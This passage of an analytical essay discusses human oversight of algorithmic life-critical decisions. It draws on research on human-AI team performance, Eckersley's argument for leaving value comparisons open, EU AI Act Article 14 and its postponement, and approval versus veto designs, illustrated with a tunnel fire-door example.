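Many laws and policies assume a much better reviewer than the lax controller. Ben Green examines such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and finds that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He argues that requiring oversight anyway creates a false sense of security and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm. The tunnel operator could blame the controller for approving every fatal closing, although the approvals hardly affected how many people died.

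Experimental results are more mixed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of which were not in the first analysis. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

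| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse when the AI was better.

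One set of experiments in that analysis used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it reject good advice and accept bad advice. Automation bias explains only some of the failures, since distrust of machines also leads people to ignore correct advice.

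These results are a reason not to add a reviewer who is worse at the task than the software, but they don't settle whether life-critical systems need a human reviewer. They are averages across many tasks and measures, and they don't account for how many people each mistake kills. At a p of 0.03, never closing the door would be the right decision for 97 alarms out of 100 but would save nobody. A controller who approved all 3 real alarms and 20 false ones would be right only 80 times but would save about 10 lives.

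The comparison with the better of the two also slightly favours whichever scored higher, because when people and AI do about equally well, chance helps decide which has the higher measured score, as with the optimiser's curse. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. In the 2026 analysis, AI agents also found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included the AI working alone. It also left out simple prediction models, so it provides little evidence about scores like those for livers or ventilators.

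In the newer experiments, human-AI combinations did better when the people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This suggests a better way to use people, but it is a correlation, and other features of those experiments may explain it. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts beforehand. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, people received the AI's output and then made the final decision. Explanations from the AI were associated with better human performance in the 2026 results but made no significant difference in the 2024 results.

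Dividing the work in the tunnel would mean asking the controller whether the camera shows smoke or a person, not whether the detector's figure of 0.10 looks right. The controller would then add information instead of guessing how good the software's estimate is.

### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

A camera can help with a question of fact, such as whether there is a fire. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that systems that make high-stakes decisions about lives, such as weapons and tools for allocating medical care, should also refer some questions of value to people. In his view, these systems should not have an objective that can rank every pair of outcomes with certainty.

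His argument starts from proofs in population ethics, many of them by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, that several attractive principles cannot all be true. One proof uses four principles. By the first, some group of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. By the second, if everyone in that group becomes a little better off and a vast number of people with lives barely worth living are added, the result is no worse. By the third, if enough people are added, a population of the same size in which everyone is equally well off, and slightly better off than the added people, is at least as good as that result. By the fourth, improving everyone's life slightly again makes the population better. Together, the last three principles imply that this final population is better than the original group. But its members'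 lives are still barely worth living, so by the first principle it cannot be better.

Any complete ranking of these populations must break at least one of the four principles. Eckersley would have the software leave some comparisons open. At least two in the cycle must stay open, because if only one did, the other three would settle it. Alternatively, the software could assign probabilities to different rankings. Since every ranking breaks at least one principle, the probabilities of breaking the four principles must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/4 or higher. For a cycle of n + 1 comparisons, at least one must be 1/(n + 1) or higher.

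He suggests that the software take the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next option's by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person.

An obvious objection is that the proofs compare populations of different sizes, whereas using a liver score or closing a fire door means choosing between people who already exist. Eckersley replies that conflicts between other aims probably create similar problems, and cites proofs about fairness in risk scores. Those proofs matter for triage because, if two groups have different death rates, an imperfect score generally cannot be well calibrated for both and also have the same rate of each kind of error in both. But this is a conflict between two standards for a score, not a cycle of comparisons between outcomes, so the 1/(n + 1) minimum does not apply.

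Someone could also reject one of the principles. Huemer, for example, accepts that a large enough population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a view into software while people disagree so much about it. Public bodies still have to make the choice, but the disagreement is a good reason not to hide it in a formula.

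Asking a person does not remove the conflict either. Eckersley accepts that people who answer a series of such questions can go through the same cycle. Asking, doing nothing and choosing at random all have drawbacks, as he also admits, and in the tunnel doing nothing leaves eight people behind an open door.

His rule has another weakness if software applies it to facts as well as values. The rule depends on how likely an option is to be better, but not on how much better it would be. When p is 0.10, leaving the door open has a 90% chance of being the better choice, so software following the rule would probably leave it open, even though closing it saves more lives on average. A designer could avoid this by calculating expected outcomes first and using the rule only where people disagree about how to value those outcomes, such as how much extra weight to give a death that the door causes.

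### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

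Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also sets no standard for how many errors the overseers must catch. The controller who approves 95% of false alarms could still have a stop button, a training certificate and a full understanding of automation bias. Green's criticism applies unless regulators ask for evidence that the oversight works.

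These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by European safety law, such as many medical devices. The Act does not cover purely military systems, and cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own safety rules.

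### Approval, veto and control in advance

When the controller is away or distracted, the tunnel door stays open if closing it requires their approval, but closes if they have only a veto. When p is 0.03, staying open is better by 0.26 lives, and when p is 0.30, closing is better by 1.90. Approval is therefore safer for alarms below the decision threshold, and a veto is safer for those above it.

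A veto also avoids the delay, if people can still undo the action. Suppose the gas reached the worker only 20 seconds after the door closed, and a controller who was always right could reopen the door in time. The system would gain 7.5p lives instead of 6.7p. But a person with a veto has to notice a problem without being asked. A veto also helps little when the harm is immediate, as when a car brakes hard in front of a truck.

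People can also control the system in advance by choosing its objective, weights and thresholds and by checking its results. If the tunnel's engineers learned that only 3% of alarms were real and corrected the stated probability, the door would stay open. The average result would rise from −0.26 to 0, which is more than half the improvement a perfect controller would achieve, with no delay. The engineers could also add the worker to the calculation or install a siren, neither of which a controller can do in 20 seconds. At Überlingen there was too little time to weigh two conflicting instructions. Pilots are now required to follow the collision avoidance system, so they know before takeoff which instruction to obey.

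People who set a system's rules in advance cannot use facts that appear only in a particular case, such as a camera image showing that a tunnel is empty. Setting rules in advance also fails if nobody checks the results or nobody has the authority to change the rules. It should still come first in any system of this kind, with human approval added where there is time to ask and the reviewer has independent information. A veto suits cases where delay is harmful, people can still reverse the action and the operator can recognise an error.

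An operator can test a reviewer by staging false alarms and counting how many the reviewer approves. If 3% of the tunnel's alarms are real and the controller approves all the real ones, the door saves more people than it kills only if the controller approves fewer than about 41% of the false alarms.
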